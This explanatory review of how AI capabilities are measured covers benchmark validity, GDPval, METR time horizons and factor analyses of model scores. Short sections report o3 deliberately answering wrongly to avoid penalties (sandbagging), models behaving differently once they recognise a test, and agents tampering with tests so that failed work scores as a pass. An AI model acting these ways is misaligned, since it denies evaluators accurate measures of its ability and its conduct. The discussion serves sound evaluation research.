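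The claim that Astra matches humans is also based on its results with the Provider Adapter. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize said, in a statement OpenAI quoted at the launch, that Astra had effectively reached human parity on the benchmark because it beat the human baseline for action efficiency on 96% of levels. The baseline is the median number of actions among people who completed the level. ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is an AGI, and notes that the games have fixed rules and goals, unlike most of the real world. It now plans to publish both scores for each model.

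### A review of 445 benchmarks

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, examined how well designers of language-model benchmarks support their claims about what the benchmarks measure. They began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, published up to 2024. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, and a language model cut them to 522. A team of 29 experts read those and kept 445. For each benchmark, a reviewer recorded how the designers defined what they wanted to measure, how they chose and scored the tasks, and what they claimed.

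Almost every paper had a weakness somewhere:

| Weakness | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| No definition of what the benchmark measures | 21.8% |
| A definition that experts dispute | 47.8% of those with a definition |
| Tasks chosen at least partly because the data were easy to get | 39.3% |
| No statistical test or estimate of uncertainty when comparing results | 84.0% |
| No evidence offered for construct validity | 46.6% |

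Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. These shares are approximate because reviewers agreed only moderately (.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) on the 46 papers that two people coded. The last row may overstate how often designers had evidence, because the reviewers accepted as evidence even an author's suggestion that a design better captured what users want.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations. Designers should define what they are measuring, measure only that, choose representative tasks, acknowledge the limits of reused data, prepare for models to have seen the tasks, use statistics to compare models, analyse errors, and argue explicitly for construct validity. To measure only the intended ability, for example, they suggest testing separately whether a model can produce the required answer format. (A later section covers attempts to extract separate abilities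 from benchmark scores with factor analysis.)

Several of these recommendations would have helped with the benchmarks above. An error analysis of τ-bench would probably have revealed the wrong answer keys, and a private set of tasks would have made memorised fixes in SWE-bench easier to notice. The advice also applies to the harness. GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, requires arithmetic as well as reasoning, and its designers gave their own model a calculator. Bean and colleagues would build the calculation into the benchmark so that scores don't depend on whether a developer supplied a calculator. Memory in ARC-AGI-3 raises the same issue, but it is harder to settle because remembering what one has learned is arguably part of the ability being tested.

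The review leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, and it stops at 2024, before many agent benchmarks came out. Its percentages are therefore not estimates for agent benchmarks in particular.

### Is the agent trying?

Pass rates also depend on the agent trying to pass, which is one of the conditions for maximum performance. Employers can usually assume that job applicants are trying, because they want the job.

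A language model may not always try to do well on a test. Kirgis and colleagues cite a test in which OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it would be penalised for doing too well on physics questions and so should answer incorrectly on purpose. Researchers call this sandbagging. In another case, o3 considered underperforming but then answered honestly, so its score didn't reveal that it had considered doing so. These examples don't show how common sandbagging is, but they show why a low score might not mean low ability.

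Suppose an agent could pass a share p of the tasks and deliberately fails a share s of those. Its pass rate is

p × (1 − s)

An agent that could pass 80% of the tasks but doesn't try on half of those scores 40%, the same as an agent that could pass only 40% and always tries.

Evidence that models can recognise tests makes this harder to dismiss. A model that recognises a test may still behave as it would elsewhere, but an evaluator can no longer assume so. On a test of ability, the main risk is that the agent holds back. A genuine pass still shows that it can do the task, but a failure could mean either that it can't or that it held back.

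A test of how the agent tends to behave can instead overstate how well it behaves in use. An agent that refuses improper refunds only when it recognises a test would get an excellent score but cost the airline a lot of money. A failure would therefore be more informative than a pass. To check for this problem, the airline could compare the agent's refund decisions in the test with its decisions in similar conversations with real customers. Reading the agent's reasoning may also help, although an agent can recognise a test without mentioning it.

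## Human work as the yardstick: GDPval and METR's time horizon

The ability scale of an item-response model has no natural units, so an agent's ability score of 1.3 is of little use to an employer. Two widely cited measures use human work as the yardstick instead. OpenAI's GDPval compares an AI system's finished work with a professional's. METR's time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can complete by how long they would take a skilled person.

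### Drawing tasks from occupations

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) drew the tasks in *GDPval* from occupations in the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product. Within each sector, they chose the occupations with the largest total pay among those whose work is mostly digital. An occupation qualified as mostly digital if GPT-4o labelled at least 60% of the tasks O*NET lists for it as digital, with more weight given to important and frequent tasks. People in the resulting 44 occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year.

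Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote tasks based on work they had done. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and a deliverable such as a spreadsheet, a slide deck or a design file. The professionals matched their requests to O*NET's task lists so that the set would cover each occupation broadly, and each task then went through at least three human reviews. The average task takes an expert seven hours. The full set has 1,320 tasks, 30 per occupation. OpenAI has published 220 of them, five per occupation, and the scores come from this subset.

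GDPval is therefore a set of work samples chosen by something close to job analysis. It has no separate scores for planning or communication. It has only five tasks per occupation, so the overall score is much more trustworthy than a score for accountants alone.

### Blind comparisons with an expert's work

Graders from the relevant occupation see the request, the reference files and two or more unlabelled deliverables, which they rank. Each comparison takes them more than an hour on average. OpenAI generated three deliverables per task with each model and had three people grade each one, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. A model's score is the share of comparisons in which the grader thought its work was at least as good as the human expert's.

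Claude Opus 4.1 did best of the seven models in the 2025 paper, winning or tying 47.6% of its comparisons with experts. Developers have released much stronger models since, so this figure doesn't describe current systems. It also makes the model look closer to parity than it was, because ties count in the model's favour. If graders called 10% of comparisons a tie, a model exactly as good as the experts would win 45% and score 55%.

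Human graders agreed with each other on 71% of comparisons. Some of the disagreement was probably about taste, since graders considered style and layout as well as correctness. Claude Opus 4.1 was strongest on appearance and GPT-5 on accuracy, so a company that mainly wants correct calculations might reasonably have preferred GPT-5 despite its lower score. OpenAI also trained a model to grade the work. It agreed with human graders 66% of the time, close to the human rate, but Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend human experts.

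The comparisons weren't perfectly blind either. Grok sometimes referred to itself by name, and OpenAI's models often used em dashes, so an experienced grader could have guessed which deliverable came from a model.

As on ARC-AGI-3, some of the score depended on how OpenAI set up the test. Many of GPT-5's losses came from ugly formatting. When prompted to turn its files into images and check the layout, it inspected its work 97% of the time instead of 15%, and its win rate rose by 5 percentage points.

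### Whole freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), published in the same month as GDPval, reports that the best agent completed only 2.5% of projects to an acceptable standard. Both this figure and OpenAI's predate the current models, but the large gap between them is still instructive.

The index consists of 240 projects, most of which freelancers had already done and agreed to sell to the researchers. They include game development, product design, architecture and data analysis. The median project had taken 11.5 hours, but a few very long projects raised the mean to 28.9 hours. An agent receives the freelancer's brief and input files. Evaluators then compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a "reasonable client" would accept it as the commissioned work.

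Mazeika and colleagues first tried scoring each project with a detailed rubric, but found that a deliverable could satisfy the rubric and still fall short of professional standards, especially in design. They switched to a single judgement of the whole deliverable, with a written justification. They report that evaluators agreed more than 94% of the time, but because nearly every deliverable failed, much of that agreement could be due to chance. Two evaluators who each accepted a random 2.5% of deliverables would agree about 95% of the time.

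Several differences between the tests could explain the gap. Mazeika and colleagues think GDPval concentrates on work that many professions share, such as writing, searching the web and administration, which models already did well. The projects in their own test involve a lot of audio, video and three-dimensional design. Projects also have many parts, and a client can reject the whole project because of one bad part. If an agent does each of ten parts acceptably 70% of the time, and the parts are independent, it would get the whole project right only about 3% of the time (0.7¹⁰).

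GDPval and the Remote Labor Index also judge work differently. An AI's deliverable can win in GDPval because the expert's was worse, even if a client would have rejected both. Remote Labor Index evaluators compare an "alternative" with a "reference", so they know which one is the standard, whereas GDPval's graders have to infer this from clues.

Both tests leave out a large part of professional work. GDPval excludes tasks that depend on talking to other people or on unwritten knowledge. The Remote Labor Index excludes projects that need interaction with the client, although a freelancer may spend hours finding out what a client wants. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did worse when the request contained less context, so scores on fully specified tasks probably overstate their ability.

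### How METR computes a time horizon

METR wanted to explain why AI agents with impressive knowledge couldn't reliably do the work of a remote assistant. Its *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) suggests that agents struggle more with stringing many steps together than with single steps. If so, they should fail more often on longer tasks, and METR found that the time human experts took on a task strongly predicted whether a model would succeed at it. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, turned this relationship into a measure of AI capability in human terms, because it was unclear what ordinary benchmark scores meant for the real world.

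The method has four steps:

1. Skilled people attempt each task while METR times them, typically about four attempts per task. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives a very slow attempt less influence than an ordinary average would. Times of 30, 60 and 120 minutes have a geometric mean of 60 minutes and an ordinary mean of 70.
2. An agent attempts each task six times, and a program scores every attempt as a success or a failure.
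3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time.
4. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

where t is the human time for the task, h is the agent's 50% horizon, and β is how quickly success declines each time the task doubles in length. Apart from β, this is the Rasch model with log₂ h as the agent's ability and log₂ t as the task's difficulty. But an ordinary item-response model would estimate difficulty from the agents' own results, and METR takes it from human times.

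### A worked example: Claude Opus 4.5

On METR's original tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes, given as "4 hours and 50 minutes" in the AXRP podcast episode *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026). Its 80% horizon was 27 minutes. These two values determine the curve. The odds of success fall from 4 to 1 at 27 minutes to even at 289 minutes, so their natural logarithm falls from 1.386 to 0. Task length doubles log₂(289/27), or 3.42, times over that range, so the slope β is 1.386/3.42, or about 0.405. Each doubling in length therefore cuts the odds of success by about a third.

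An eight-hour task is 480 minutes long, which is 0.73 doublings above the horizon:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(0.405 × 0.73)) ≈ 0.43

So the predicted chance of success falls from 50% to 43% as task length rises from nearly five hours to eight. The agent's success declines gradually as tasks get longer, both below and above the horizon, although the word "horizon" suggests a limit beyond which it can't go.

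Because the slope is shallow, the same curve reaches 99% success only for tasks that take a person about seven seconds. Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a 50% bar doesn't address reliability, which he considers the main problem with generative AI. METR replies to such complaints that measuring a 99% horizon would take many more very short tasks, and that a few broken ones could ruin the estimate. Both points are fair. An employer that needs 99% reliability shouldn't plan around the five-hour figure, or around the seven-second figure, since it is too far from most of the data.

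A simpler theory is that an agent has the same small chance of a fatal mistake for every minute a task would take a human. Its success rate would then have a half-life, a possibility that *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) raises in its title. With a half-life of 289 minutes, Opus 4.5 would succeed on about 94% of 27-minute tasks and about 32% of eight-hour tasks. The fitted curve is flatter, giving 80% and 43%. One likely reason is that tasks of equal length vary a great deal in how hard they are for a model.

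METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. To return to Borsboom and colleagues' question about what a probability of passing means, here it reflects both differences between tasks and variation between attempts at the same task. An employer with a particular two-hour task should try the agent on it several times, because the agent's chance of success may be close to 0% or 100%.

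### METR's own cautions

A five-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person five hours, not to how long an agent works alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The human times are also for someone with little background on the task, such as a new employee or an outside contractor. A programmer who already knows the code might finish a "two-hour" task much sooner.

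METR's tasks come almost entirely from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR found similar growth in other fields but very different horizons, and expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. Its tasks are also cleaner than most jobs, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Agents did worse on messier tasks in the original research, and follow-up work found that they did substantially worse when people judged their work as a whole. The Remote Labor Index also relies on people to judge whole projects, so scoring may explain some of the gap between its results and METR's.

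The numbers are also imprecise. When METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks in January, its estimates for the same models changed. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, Opus 4.5's rose by 11%, and the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. In March, METR (2026) described a correction to the fitting procedure that lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, and warned that such choices matter more when models solve most of the tasks.

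*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks, so the results gave little evidence of where its abilities ended. METR has since labelled all measurements above 16 hours on those tasks unreliable.

### Is human time a good measure of difficulty?

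Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, report that METR had no valid measured human time for 29% of its 228 tasks and used an expert's estimate instead. The problem is worst for tasks that take eight hours or more, which matter most for the newest models. Only five of these 31 tasks have measured times.

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin also argues that the people METR timed are a small and biased sample. METR says they have about five years' relevant experience on average and that most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. If they take 50% longer than typical professionals on every task, every horizon is 50% too long, but the time it takes horizons to double is unaffected. If the percentage error grows with task length, the trend is wrong too. There are too few measured times for long tasks to rule this out.

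Even perfectly measured human time wouldn't be equivalent to difficulty for a model. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* notes that AI systems struggle with some simple spatial puzzles that people solve quickly, and can quickly do other tasks that would take a person extremely long. METR deliberately excludes some tasks of the second kind. It doesn't count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a 1,000-hour task, or a search through ten million words as a long task, because many people or many copies of a model could share the work. This is a sensible definition of a long task, but it also removes cases in which human time would be a very poor guide to difficulty.

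Nguyen and Fithian tested the relationship between human time and difficulty on the tasks that remain. They estimated each task's difficulty from the results of 26 AI systems. They let the relationship take any shape in which longer tasks were never easier on average, rather than assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Human time tracked difficulty well overall, but difficulty barely rose between tasks that take people about 2 minutes and those that take about 30.

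An AI system whose horizon grew from 3 minutes to 30 had therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grew from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both increases are tenfold. Nguyen and Fithian's curves also predicted results on held-out tasks better than METR's did. They don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but their results make it hard to say that each doubling represents an equal gain in ability.

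The mix of tasks at each length can also distort the results. *How to game the METR plot* argues that METR tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on only about six tasks of two to four hours, mostly from cybersecurity contests. A developer could then raise its model's horizon by training on such contests. Readers of the chart would conclude that the model could handle longer tasks, when it had only become better at one kind of task.

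### How to score an agent that cheats

Some agents get the scoring program to record a success without doing the task as intended, for instance by tampering with the tests. METR checks for this after every evaluation. Language models, keyword searches and staff flag suspicious attempts, then several people review them and decide whether to change the scores.

These decisions can affect the result more than anything else in the analysis. In June 2026, METR reported that the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours, or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored cheating.

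The range is so wide partly because the curve is shallow. If Sol's curve had the same slope as Opus 4.5's, its success rate on 11.3-hour tasks would have to rise from 50% to about 75% to raise the horizon from 11.3 to 71 hours, and to about 87% to raise it to 270 hours. These differences in pass rate are large, but far smaller than a 24-fold difference in hours suggests. METR had few tasks anywhere near that long, so a modest number of disputed attempts could easily produce these differences.

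An evaluator has three obvious ways to score an attempt in which the agent cheated, and each can mislead. Counting it as a success gives the agent credit for work it didn't do. Counting it as a failure may understate the agent's ability, because an agent that found a shortcut might also have been able to do the task properly. Leaving it out makes the agent look better if it cheats mostly on tasks it can't do. An evaluator who wants to know whether the agent will deliver usable work should count cheating as failure. If the concern is instead what the agent is capable of, that score is a lower bound, and the evaluator would learn more by blocking the shortcut and running the task again.

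### Longer tasks, judgement and ordinary work

In November 2026, METR replaced its ageing set of tasks with an updated one, presented in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new set includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length still doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

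The models did much worse on tasks that require judgement. METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Neither result is easy to express in hours, because assigning the design task a longer human completion time would not show what was wrong with the models' designs.

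Records from AI companies provide another check. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by October its agents succeeded at 46% of internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and at 35% of those that would take four to eight. In March the figures were 23% and 13%. Fitting a METR-style curve to the two October values would give a 50% time horizon of a little over two hours, far less than a working week.

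In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses the companies' data to estimate the length of task that AI agents complete with 80% success. After adjusting for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, he puts it at about 9 minutes inside Google and 16 minutes inside OpenAI. METR-style projections for current models at the same success rate are 41 times longer than the Google figure and 33 times longer than the OpenAI figure.

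Part of this gap arises because METR's times come from its own testers, and Naam notes that an expert in the relevant field may need as little as a tenth as long. Even a full tenfold adjustment would leave a three- to fourfold gap, and the projections themselves rely on a general index of AI capability because METR's tasks had become too easy to measure the newest models. The remaining difference is roughly what one would expect from METR's warnings about messy work. Naam is right that nobody should read the chart as a forecast for an ordinary research job, but the companies' data don't show that METR measured its own tasks wrongly.

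In OpenAI's figures, its agents' success rate also varied widely with the kind of work. It was 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them and 25% for writing code for the systems that serve its models.

Test conditions also matter. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tries to measure the model when it has to answer without writing out its reasoning. It estimates a 50% horizon between eight minutes and an hour, on a different set of tasks.

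METR has also compared AI agents with humans by cost. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and a human achieve the same improvement. The agent is cheaper below that budget, and the human is cheaper above it. METR tested six models on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, and estimated horizons between $0 and $3,300.

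Unlike a pass mark, this measure counts partial progress, and it includes the cost of computing for experiments. But human work is still difficult to measure. The estimate that people spend about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed came from interviews with two contributors and a language model's guesses about the effort behind each improvement. The contributors said most of their time had gone into ideas that didn't work.

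## Factor analysis of model scores: is there a general ability?

A time horizon ranks models with a single number, as if they differed mainly in how capable they are overall. Since 1904, when Charles Spearman proposed a general factor of intelligence, psychologists have debated whether people differ this way. Their main tool is factor analysis, which researchers have recently applied to language models.

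### The general factor in people

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Someone with good verbal skills, for example, probably has a better memory than average. Across a wide range of tests, the average correlation is about .45 to .50, according to Ilić and Gignac's *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2024).

Factor analysis looks for a few unobserved variables, called factors, that could account for such correlations. With only one factor, the model for each test is

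score = loading × factor + error

The loading measures how strongly the test depends on the factor. The error covers everything specific to that test, including chance. If all the variables are standardised, the correlation between two tests that share only this factor is the product of their loadings. A vocabulary test with a loading of .8 and a memory test with a loading of .6 would have a correlation of .48. The factor would account for 64% of the variance in vocabulary scores (.8²) and 36% of the variance in memory scores (.6²).

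In human data, every test usually loads on the largest factor. Psychologists call this the general factor, or g, and it accounts for 40% to 50% of the variance in test scores. Some tests, such as two arithmetic tests, correlate with each other more strongly than g predicts, so psychologists add narrower factors.

The Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) model, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll, combines the results of many such analyses. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) explains that the model has g at the top, 16 broad abilities below it and more than 80 narrow ones at the bottom. The broad abilities include fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems), short-term memory and smell.

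The scores may correlate because people have some general ability that helps with every test, or because most tests draw on several abilities at once, so that any two tests share some of them. Either would produce a general factor, so finding one doesn't show why the scores correlate.

### The first factor analyses of language models

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analysed the scores of 29 language models on 27 tasks, such as answering questions about a passage, solving mathematics problems and predicting the next word of a text. The average correlation between tasks was .56. Three factors, which Burnell and colleagues named comprehension, language modelling and reasoning, accounted for 82% of the variance.

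They acknowledge that such names are partly subjective. For example, a test of social bias and a test of spotting toxic comments both loaded strongly on "reasoning". The factor model also fitted the data poorly, which they expected with so few language models, but a second statistical method found similar factors.

Another problem is that the reasoning factor may mostly describe how two closely related OpenAI models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, differed from the other 27. They scored 3.11 and 3.58 on the factor, while no other model scored above 1.04, and they account for almost 80% of the variance in the reasoning scores. Anything unusual about their training could have caused this difference.

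Ilić and Gignac had a much larger sample. They took 3,862 models from a public leaderboard and cut them to 591, mainly by removing near-duplicates. They chose 12 tests to represent four broad CHC abilities: fluid reasoning, quantitative knowledge, reading and writing, and knowledge of specific domains. A statistical model with these four abilities under a general factor produced negative variances, which are impossible. They settled on a model with a general factor, which accounted for 65.6% of the variance, and one other factor that combined reading with knowledge.

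The general factor was stronger in this sample than in people, possibly in part because of the choice of tests. Nine of the 12 tests came from the same set of multiple-choice questions, and scores can correlate because of a shared format, as Campbell and Fiske warned. None of the tests involved spatial ability. Ilić and Gignac called the factor "artificial general ability" and avoided the word "intelligence", partly for this reason and partly because high scores might reflect what a model had learned in training more than an ability to solve new problems.

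### Separating ability from size

The general factor also correlated at .54 with the number of parameters (the adjustable values in a model's network), the usual measure of a model's size. Kearns (2025) argues in an Oxford master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, that the factor is largely a stand-in for size.

A general factor in model scores can mostly reflect size, since larger models tend to do better on most tests. If two tests each correlate at .7 with size and have nothing else in common, they will correlate with each other at .49. Age can have the same effect on children's scores. If a researcher tests children aged 4 to 14 on vocabulary, arithmetic and running, the older children will do better on all three, so the scores will correlate and factor analysis will find a general factor. Calling it "general ability" would be misleading, because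 it mostly reflects age.

Kearns tested this idea on the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public collection of scores for open-source models. The data cover 4,395 models and 19 sets of multiple-choice puzzles, with tasks such as detecting sarcasm, evaluating logical formulas and tracking objects as they change places. The average correlation between scores on the sets was .64, and it fell to .48 after Kearns removed the part of each score that model size predicted. So size explains some of the correlation, but the remaining correlation is about as high as the one in people.

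Kearns's "structured capabilities model" treats size as something that influences abilities:

ability = w × log(size) + remainder

transformed score = sum of (loading × ability) + error

The first equation applies to each ability separately, so one ability can depend on size more than another does. The remainder lets two models of the same size differ, perhaps because one had better training data. The second equation is an ordinary factor model with several factors (Kearns used five). Kearns transforms the scores first because the relationship between ability and score is S-shaped. Scores can't exceed 100%, and on multiple-choice questions even a model that guesses gets some right.

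An ordinary factor model fitted to the raw scores had one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variance that the puzzles shared. In the structured model, which uses transformed scores and includes size, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. When Kearns used the transformed scores without size, the figures were 41%, 37% and 14%. The transformation therefore broke up the general factor, and the size term had little to do with it, although Kearns concludes that the general factor was an illusion created by size. Including size improved two standard measures of fit that penalise complexity, but made other measures slightly worse.

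It is also unclear whether the three factors are separate abilities, because they may partly reflect how difficult the puzzles are. Scores on the first factor, which covers simple puzzles such as counting objects, improve earliest as models grow. The third covers puzzles with many steps and appears mainly in the largest models. The second falls between them.

Kearns then tested how well the model predicts scores. For each set of puzzles, Kearns estimated the AI models' abilities from the other 18 sets, then used the lowest 80% of scores on that set to predict the highest 20%. The average squared error, on the transformed scale, was 1.16, compared with 3.56 when predicting from size alone. The error was 1.47 for observational scaling laws, an existing method that summarises the scores without allowing for errors specific to each test.

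The difference between 1.16 and 1.47 is not statistically significant (p = .64), and about 70% of it comes from a single set of puzzles. The comparison with size is more informative. Kearns regards the older method's main component as another stand-in for size, but that method predicted far better than size did, so its components evidently contain a good deal of other information about the models.

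### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research organisation Epoch AI reduces many benchmarks to one score per model. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind this index. It fits the equation

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

This is the Rasch model with a separate slope for each benchmark, applied to scores on whole benchmarks instead of single questions. In their results, GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65 and the original GPT-4 has 1.60. For a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3, the equation predicts a score of 88% for GPT-5 and 23% for GPT-4.

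The main advantage is that the models don't all have to be tested on the same benchmarks. The data consisted of 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. If models A and B share one benchmark, and B and C share another, the method can place A and C on the same scale. This helps compare models over long periods, because benchmarks often become too easy for newer models within months or a few years.

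The scale has no natural zero or unit. *Frontier Lag* (2026) reports that Epoch's index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch could have chosen 30 and 50 instead, so a score 15% higher doesn't mean GPT-5 is 15% more capable.

The index is not evidence for a general ability either, because the method assumes one. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that no single number can capture everything a model can do, and say they chose one for simplicity. Claude models did better than the equation predicted on the programming tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and several did worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Gemini models tended to show the reverse. These differences matter most when choosing among the best models, because the top ten were within about 0.2 units of one another. A developer's specialism could easily matter more than its model's overall score.

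### Models are not a random sample

A factor describes how the members of a group differ, and Borsboom and colleagues argued that it need not correspond to anything inside any one member. The population of language models also creates problems for factor analysis. Many models on public leaderboards are modified versions of the same few originals, and developers train most models on similar text from the internet. In Burnell and colleagues' sample of 29 models, 17 came from OpenAI or Cohere. Kearns adds that companies may release only the models that do well in internal tests, and that the population changes so fast that factors found one year may not recur the next.

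If richer developers bought more training data of every kind, their models would be trained on more mathematics and more history than other models, so scores in the two subjects would correlate. The developers' budgets would then produce a general factor even if every model used completely separate mechanisms for mathematics and history. To look for a shared mechanism, a researcher could train one model further on mathematics alone and check whether its history score improves.

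A factor can still be useful for prediction without a mechanism behind it. Ho and colleagues found that their capability scores explained 85% of the variance in the logarithm of METR's time horizons, compared with a median of 62% for single benchmarks.

However, the forecast depends on new models resembling old ones. In Burnell and colleagues' data, models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of .44) but worse at language modelling (−.50). If a new training method has similarly uneven effects, an overall score could predict newer models' results badly even if it worked for older ones. None of the three factor analyses includes tests of agents working with tools, so they don't show whether agents differ in a general ability to carry out long tasks.

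### Starting from the human list of abilities

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, take the list of abilities from research on people instead of looking for factors in models. They define artificial general intelligence as AI that at least equals a well-educated adult, both in the range of its mental abilities and in how good it is at each. Their test covers ten abilities based on the CHC model and leaves out physical ones such as touch and movement. Each ability is worth 10% of the total:

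| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

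Both models, which are no longer current, scored zero for storing new long-term memories. Developers can partly compensate by giving a model a long record of earlier work to read each time. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that this hides the weakness and becomes impractical for tasks that require days or weeks of accumulated experience. A benchmark of short tasks would probably miss the weakness. So would a competency model built by comparing outstanding workers with typical ones, because both groups can form long-term memories.

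Another advantage of choosing the CHC model is that psychologists have spent a century developing and checking the tests behind it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) also credits the definition with a clear comparison group, the well-educated adult, but criticizes it for not specifying whether a system has to show an ability on its own initiative or only when prompted. This distinction matters a great deal for agents.

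Kearns argues that people and language models are too different for the CHC model to be applied to both without distortion. Ilić and Gignac did not find four of its abilities in language models, which supports this argument. But the objection is weaker when the CHC model is used to define what an AI system should be able to do than when it is used to explain how language models work. Anyone who claims that an AI system can do whatever an educated adult can do needs a list of what such adults can do, whether or not the items on it are separate abilities in the system.

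The objection applies more strongly to interpreting the scores. A psychologist can estimate someone's working memory from a short test of recalling digits, because people's scores on that test correlate with their scores on other tests of working memory. An evaluator has to check whether these scores also correlate in models. Hendrycks and colleagues reduce this problem by testing many narrow abilities, but a combined score can still be hard to interpret as a measure of one ability. For example, GPT-5's 3% for speed combines full marks for reading, writing and simple arithmetic with zero for reaction times and moving a mouse pointer.

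The equal weights are also open to dispute. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asks whether a system that can't retain anything new should count as generally intelligent, however well it does on other abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues share the concern, since a system could score 90% overall with no long-term memory storage. If memory storage counted for 30% and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally, GPT-5's total would fall from 57% to 44%. They accept that other weights could be reasonable and recommend reporting all ten scores alongside the total.

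## Cognitive profiles: one set of ability scales for AI systems and jobs

Factor analysis derives abilities from the differences between many models' scores, so its results can change when developers release new models. Evaluators can instead choose the abilities first and rate each test question on a scale for how much of each ability it requires. They can then estimate a model's abilities from the questions it passes and fails. If they rate a job's tasks on the same scales, an employer can compare what the job requires with what a model can do.

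### Rating the demands of each question

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method of this kind called ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels". It has 18 scales, each running from 0 (the question doesn't need the ability) to 5 or more. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) describes these demands as the requirements a fully competent solver must satisfy to answer correctly.

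Eleven of the scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning, attention and understanding other minds. Five cover knowledge, from the natural sciences to everyday life. The other two cover how unusual a question is and how long it takes, which can make it harder without requiring more ability. For example, getting ten simple sums right is harder than getting one right, although each sum requires the same arithmetic. A separate rating records how hard the answer is to guess.

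Each level has a description and three example questions, much like the anchors on a behaviourally anchored rating scale. In a well-known psychological test, Sally leaves a marble in a basket, Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away, and the test-taker must say where Sally will look for it. This question might be rated level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

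Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on every scale. To check the ratings, five people rated a sample of the questions and reached a consensus. GPT-4o's ratings correlated with that consensus at .86 on average, so people and GPT-4o apply the scales in much the same way. As with retranslation, this agreement doesn't show that the scales measure separate abilities.

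A model's ability is the level of demand at which it passes half the questions. To estimate one ability, Zhou and colleagues use only questions that demand at least as much of that ability as of anything else. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B scored 4.3 for knowledge of the natural sciences and passed 62% of the questions used. Repeating the hardest 699 questions 500 times would lower the pass rate to below 40%, but the ability estimate would still be 4.3.

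This is an advantage over a pass rate, but the estimate can still mix abilities. A chemistry question at level 4 for knowledge may also be at level 4 for logic. If the model fails because of the logic, its score for knowledge still drops.

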